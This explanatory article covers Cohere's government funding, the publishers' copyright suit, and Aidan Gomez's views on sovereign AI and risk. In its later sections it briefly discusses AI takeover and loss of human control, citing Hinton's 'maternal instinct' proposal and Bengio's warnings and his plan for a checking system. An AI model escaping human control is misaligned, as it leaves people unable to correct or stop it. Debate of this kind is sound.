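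The purchase of AISLE, a Czech startup that uses AI to find and fix security flaws in software, is at an earlier stage. Cohere announced a letter of intent, which usually sets out a planned deal and leaves the binding contract for later, although McLauchlan wrote that Cohere bought the startup in October.

### The Canadian government's stake

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced in Montreal on 29 October 2026 that the government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere as part of the Series E. The investment is probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company, according to Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*.

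The federal government had already committed C$240 million towards computing capacity for Cohere in December 2024, and the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada invested in the company's September 2025 round. The new commitment is much larger and makes the government a direct shareholder.

The government will pay in stages, with regular reports on Cohere's progress. Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what the company has promised in return:

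- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- at least C$1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- continued Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters
- research partnerships in Canada, and openings for students and recent graduates
- continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

Cohere could keep its promise of a Canadian headquarters and still open a second one in Berlin. It has committed to spend slightly more on Canadian computing infrastructure than the government's whole investment. That investment comes to as much as C$1.6 million per promised job, which would be poor value if creating jobs were its only purpose. The case for it depends on what the shares will be worth and on keeping the company in Canada.

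AI minister Evan Solomon emphasises the second point. In an interview in *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026), he described his job as giving companies reasons to stay, after Canada had lost AI chip companies to foreign buyers and to the United States. Finance minister François-Philippe Champagne argues that strategic industries need scale and that other countries support their own AI companies. *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (Riehl, 2026) reports that he would consider similar deals. Carney argues that a strong domestic supplier gives Canadian organisations more say over where their sensitive data goes. Gomez makes a similar case for sovereign AI.

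The Conservative MP Adam Chambers welcomed Cohere's growth but asked why it needed public money. He told McIntyre that if the terms were good, private investors and Canada's large pension funds should have been willing to provide the capital. PSP Investments, which manages federal employees' pensions, had already led the 2024 round and invested again in 2025, and a large Ontario pension plan had also invested. These investments strengthen Chambers's objection because they show that Cohere could raise money without the government.

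The best reply is probably that private investors would not have asked for jobs, computing centres and a headquarters in Canada. But that argument holds only if the government can enforce those promises. The public can't yet judge whether it can, because Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state-owned company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms. Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, has asked what happens if someone buys Cohere or the company breaks its commitments.

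Lewis also asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own. If the government pays the full C$1.6 billion at the announced valuation and Cohere raises its full target, the stake would be 1.6/35.7, or about 4.5%. A shareholder of that size normally has little influence unless the contract gives it special rights. The government might have more influence through its power to withhold later payments.

Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a group that campaigns for economic growth, raised a different concern, that the government is coming to own, fund, buy from and regulate the same businesses. Soltys put this concern to Solomon. A government that owns part of Cohere gains when Cohere wins public contracts and may lose when it regulates the company strictly. Rivals could reasonably doubt they would be treated equally. Staged payments and progress reports do not address this conflict of interest, and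 a small stake reduces only the financial incentive. The political incentive is larger because ministers have publicly tied themselves to Cohere's success. Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of the BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, also objected, arguing that the deal undermines the case for strategic public investment.

### The publishers' lawsuit

In February 2025, fourteen publishers, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Forbes, sued Cohere in a federal court in New York. They accused it of copying their articles without permission to train its models, and of displaying long extracts or whole articles to users. The second accusation partly concerns the retrieval process described above. When the search step fetches a news article and passes it to Command, the answer can reproduce the text or summarise it so fully that the user doesn't need to visit the publisher's site.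 The publishers also alleged that Cohere violated their trademarks by attributing invented articles to them.

Cohere called the suit "misguided and frivolous" and defended its training practices. In May 2025 it asked the court to dismiss part of the case, including the claims about summaries and trademarks, but not the central claim about training. It argued that the publishers had used its software in an artificial way to produce the examples they complained of, and that summaries conveying facts do not infringe copyright.

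Judge Colleen McMahon rejected the request in November 2025 and let the disputed claims go ahead. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, could support a claim, so she did not rule on whether Cohere had broken the law. The case's progress since then is unclear.

The two main copyright claims would affect the business differently. A bank that uses Command to search its own files has little reason to worry about the claim over displaying news articles, but a ruling against the training itself could affect the models Cohere supplies to all its customers, including those who run them on their own machines.

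## Gomez's present role and public positions

Gomez runs Cohere and will lead the combined company once it absorbs Aleph Alpha, according to *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026). He has also sat on the board of Rivian, an American electric vehicle maker, since April 2025, and is a commissioner of the AI for Good Global Commission at the UN agency ITU. His ITU biography calls Cohere "the world's leading sovereign AI company", a phrase that probably came from Cohere.

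### The leadership and its choices

Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer, joined Cohere in 2025 after nearly eight years leading Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab. Francois Chadwick is in charge of finance, and Cohere has hired Jaya Baloo as its first chief information security officer. Ilhan Scheer of Aleph Alpha is due to become chief operating officer.

In a May 2026 interview in The Star, *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*, Pineau gave Cohere's slogan as "ROI over AGI". ROI is return on investment, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence. Pineau considers theorising about AGI a distraction and would rather work on job losses, data privacy and infrastructure security, which already worry Cohere's customers.

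Gomez has ruled out making chips at Cohere. *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won't get into the business of making chips* (2026) quotes his reason, given at the ALL IN conference in Montreal that September: "there's so much more we could do". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have all begun or explored their own chip projects. A company that designs a chip around its models can run them more cheaply and depend less on Nvidia. Cohere would probably gain less from this, because many of its customers run its models on machines they choose. Gomez said on a 2024 podcast that Cohere works with both Nvidia and AMD because customers want that choice.

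### The argument for sovereign AI

Gomez made his fullest case for sovereign AI in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice* (Gomez, 2026), an article that *Fortune* published on 17 June, during the week of the G7 summit. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will shape countries' economic security and independence for decades.
2. A country that rents AI from a foreign company gives up control, since a change in company policy or in international politics can cut off its access.
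3. The United States had just restricted access to Anthropic's models, so this danger is real.
4. Subsidised models from autocratic states are no way out, because they spread those states' influence.
5. Democracies should therefore use a range of providers and take custody of the models they rely on.

Gomez compares this with energy and critical minerals, where democracies learned the danger of relying on a single source. He also complains that "sovereignty" is often just a marketing label, and proposes three tests:

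| Test | What the customer needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The power to adapt it and to decide when it changes | Updates on the provider's schedule |
| Data | Domestic infrastructure that no outsider can access | A data centre in the region |
| Continuity | The ability to move the system and keep it running if outside services shut down | Local hosting that still depends on the provider |

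Suppose two tax offices use the same model, one over the internet and the other on its own machines. If the provider's government bans exports of the model, the first office loses access that day. The second can keep using its copy but won't get the next version.

Gomez also attended a lunch in June with G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies. By his own account, reported in French Tech Journal's *AI Pioneer Aidan Gomez Warns Democracies Are Losing the AI Race*, he told them that the country with the second most powerful language models should be a democracy, which it currently isn't. He said he had found surprising agreement that democracies should adopt AI faster and work together on child safety and cyber threats. The next day he assured sceptical journalists that even the United States agreed.

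His argument about second place differs from the one in *Fortune*, because a country could fully control a mediocre model, and a democracy could hold second place while its allies rent from it. The two aims also require different spending. Gomez told Nolan that democracies have to "back champions and not spread our bets", since few countries can afford every part of an AI system. In the same interview, he warned against any system with a single point of failure. Backing a few champions makes each of them more important, and for most countries the champion would be foreign.

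Gomez answers that Cohere gives customers the model itself. They can run it on machines disconnected from the internet, and Cohere cannot switch it off. This protects customers from a sudden loss of service, but they still need someone to supply better models later.

### Testing the argument

Cohere's products are designed to pass all three of Gomez's tests, so the company would benefit if governments adopted those tests. Pineau told the news agency AFP that some customers in Europe and Asia fear "getting locked out of US tech solutions", and that Cohere is happy to offer an alternative.

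People who don't run AI companies have reached similar conclusions. Prime Minister Mark Carney drew the same lesson from the Anthropic restriction three days before Gomez's article appeared (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). His government has since bought a stake in Cohere, which it had not announced when he spoke. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, had argued eight months earlier that Canada and similar democracies must build AI together or be dominated by the United States and China.

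The Anthropic case is good evidence that a government can cut off access without much warning, but the restriction was short. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, dates it from 12 June to 1 July. A hospital or a bank might still find three weeks without a critical system intolerable. For many other users, a better model with a small risk of interruption could be the sensible choice, but Gomez doesn't discuss that trade-off in his article.

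He also overstates what Canada and Germany have shown. The article says their technology alliance "proves" that countries can have cutting-edge AI without giving up self-determination. The alliance was about four months old at the time, and Cohere and Aleph Alpha had not yet signed their definitive agreement.

Chips are the hardest problem for the argument. Nolan describes Gomez's goal as some control over the whole chain, including the chips inside the data centres. Cohere relies on American chip designers, and the United States could restrict chip exports just as it restricted Anthropic's models. Chips already installed would keep working, so the immediate damage would be smaller than from losing access to a rented model. But Cohere would struggle to train new models, and its customers would struggle to expand.

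Gomez accepts that no country will own every layer of the AI stack and that each will need several partners. At ALL IN he argued that Canada has something to bargain with. He says in Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears* that Canada's land, cold climate and mostly clean electricity could make it "the global superpower in computing infrastructure". Canada would still have to import the chips for its data centres.

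Cohere's foreign investors, such as Nvidia and Germany's Schwarz Group, matter less because owning shares doesn't let them turn off a model running in a customer's data centre. They could influence Cohere's future plans, and Nvidia has more influence than most because it is also a supplier.

Cohere has also supported a route to sovereignty that competes with its own products. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the company signed a letter by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in favour of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A government can download and keep such a model without buying anything from Cohere, though it may well want to pay someone to install and maintain it.

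### Views on risk, 2023 to 2024

In March 2023, Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing AI systems more advanced than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In June, Gomez told the *Financial Times* that the pause was "not plausibly implementable" and that a takeover by superintelligent AI was extremely unlikely. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as calling the debate "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space".

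He was more worried about fake social media accounts that nobody can tell from real people. Operators could use thousands of them to repeat a claim until it looked like the general view, and he thought this would change people's opinions "because we're herd animals". He proposed that the major platforms verify that users are human. He also warned against chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's supervision.

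In September 2023 Cohere signed voluntary commitments that the White House had agreed with seven larger AI companies in July. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for security risks before release, protect the models' parameters from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. In an interview with Axios, Gomez welcomed the government's early involvement. He described the main dangers, such as misinformation and large-scale phishing, as "very amplified existing risk", and asked for guidelines on particular uses, such as medicine and law. He said clear rules would make Cohere and its customers more comfortable about going ahead.

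Later that month Cohere signed Canada's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, which covers areas including safety, transparency and human oversight. The government meant the code to serve until Parliament passed an AI law. That bill died in early 2025, and AI minister Evan Solomon has said he won't bring it back (Hemmadi, 2025, *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone*). Neither the code nor the White House commitments carries penalties, so signing them is weak evidence of how Cohere behaves.

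Gomez said at the Collision conference in Toronto in June 2024 that "it's going to take us a while to exceed human capabilities uniformly," according to Turtle Island News' *Cohere co-founder 'skeptical' of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios*. He doubted that science-fiction scenarios would follow even then.

By late 2026 AI had overtaken human experts in parts of mathematics. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in the field so far in "VP ≠ VNP" (November 2026). But in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

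Gomez's forecast therefore still holds because he said "uniformly." That makes it an easy forecast to meet, however, since a system could transform science or warfare long before it beat people at everything. He also gave no date for "a while," so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Amodei also wanted the US government to relax antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that AI companies could work together on safety.

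Gomez objected to that request in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay dated 13 September. He wrote that "AI needs guardrails," but argued that a few dominant companies should not write them or decide how fast the technology advances. He called this arrangement a cartel. Winnipeg Free Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reported that he told an investment summit in Toronto two days later that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be in charge of AI safety. L'Écho de Laval's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026) adds that he called the risks real and said people should be wary whenever a chief executive asks for an exception to laws against cartels.

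The essay draws on two historical cases. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three credit rating agencies without publishing how others could qualify. The agencies charged the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed control over who sold and serviced them.

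Both cases are good reasons to worry about safety rules that shut out competitors. The rating agencies also show the danger of letting companies pay for their own assessments. But neither case bears much on whether AI development should slow down, which was Amodei's main point. A government could set the pace itself, or supervise talks between companies, without handing control to a cartel.

Hanley and Rao (2026) share Gomez's suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the antitrust request "a ruse", but also propose a way to structure safety talks. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that a cartel would form, because he considers technology executives too competitive. If Hoffman is right, a voluntary slowdown would probably fail for the same reason, which strengthens the case for binding rules.

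Cohere has a stake in this dispute too. Standards written by larger rivals could be expensive for it to meet. But a slowdown that applied only to the most advanced models would give Cohere time to catch up, so opposing one isn't obviously in its interest.

At ALL IN on 16 September, Gomez told Be Giant that figures such as a 10% chance of extinction are "not a mathematical result" and mislead the public. He preferred to focus on cyber threats and bioweapons, which he called "real, tangible, measurable things".

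He is right that nobody has calculated these probabilities, but his own view in 2023 that a takeover was exceptionally improbable wasn't based on a calculation either. People often have to act on rough estimates of how likely something is, even if it has never happened, and an estimate of 10% would justify very different precautions from an estimate of one in a million.

Between 2023 and 2026, Gomez added attacks on infrastructure and help with biological weapons to a list of serious dangers that had begun with fake accounts and bad medical advice. He also came to describe AI as "the most consequential technology in human existence". His dismissal of the extinction debate and his support for regulation aimed at specific harms hardly changed, so the essay's claim that guardrails were never in dispute is fair in his case.

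### Hinton and Bengio

Two of the most prominent people who disagree with Gomez about extinction are Canadian researchers whose work helped make his possible. Geoffrey Hinton, Gomez's former coauthor and an investor in Cohere, expects AI to surpass human intelligence within his own lifetime, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). Hinton was born in 1947, so his forecast is much more definite than "a while". He ranks the change with the revolutions of Copernicus and Darwin.

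Hinton wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. Explaining the idea at a 2025 conference, he said a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Nobody yet knows how to build such an instinct, but the proposal addresses a question missing from Gomez's list of measurable risks, which is how people would keep control of a system more capable than they are.

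In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio said that humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs safeguards like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He also supported a letter from Anthropic and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies that called for an international effort to pace the automation of AI development (BetaKit, *The new AI battle line is drawn*).

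Bengio and Gomez are closer on who should judge safety than this suggests. Bengio told Hemmadi that regulators lack the expertise to police the most advanced models, and that the law should require developers to have independent auditors or insurers assess them. That would take the decision away from the companies, as Gomez wants. But developers would presumably pay the auditors, so the system would need protection against the conflict of interest in Gomez's rating agency example. Insurers have a better incentive because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, although no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Bengio fears.

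Bengio's project at LawZero, his non-profit, also depends on government support. Canada and Germany will invest up to $300 million in developing safe AI with LawZero, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026). Its planned system, Scientist AI, is meant to give reliable information and act as a check on other AI systems. Bengio told Be Giant that the system should "leapfrog" today's leading models and strengthen middle powers such as Canada and Germany. Gomez makes a similar pitch for Cohere.

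Gomez and Bengio disagree mainly over how to treat a danger that nobody can yet measure. Gomez's approach works well for phishing or cyberattacks, where early incidents show the size of the problem and whether defences help, but less well for a loss of control that might be irreversible, because the first clear measurement could come too late to act on. Bengio would accept slower progress to reduce that risk, while Gomez thinks discussing it at length draws attention away from harms that are already happening.
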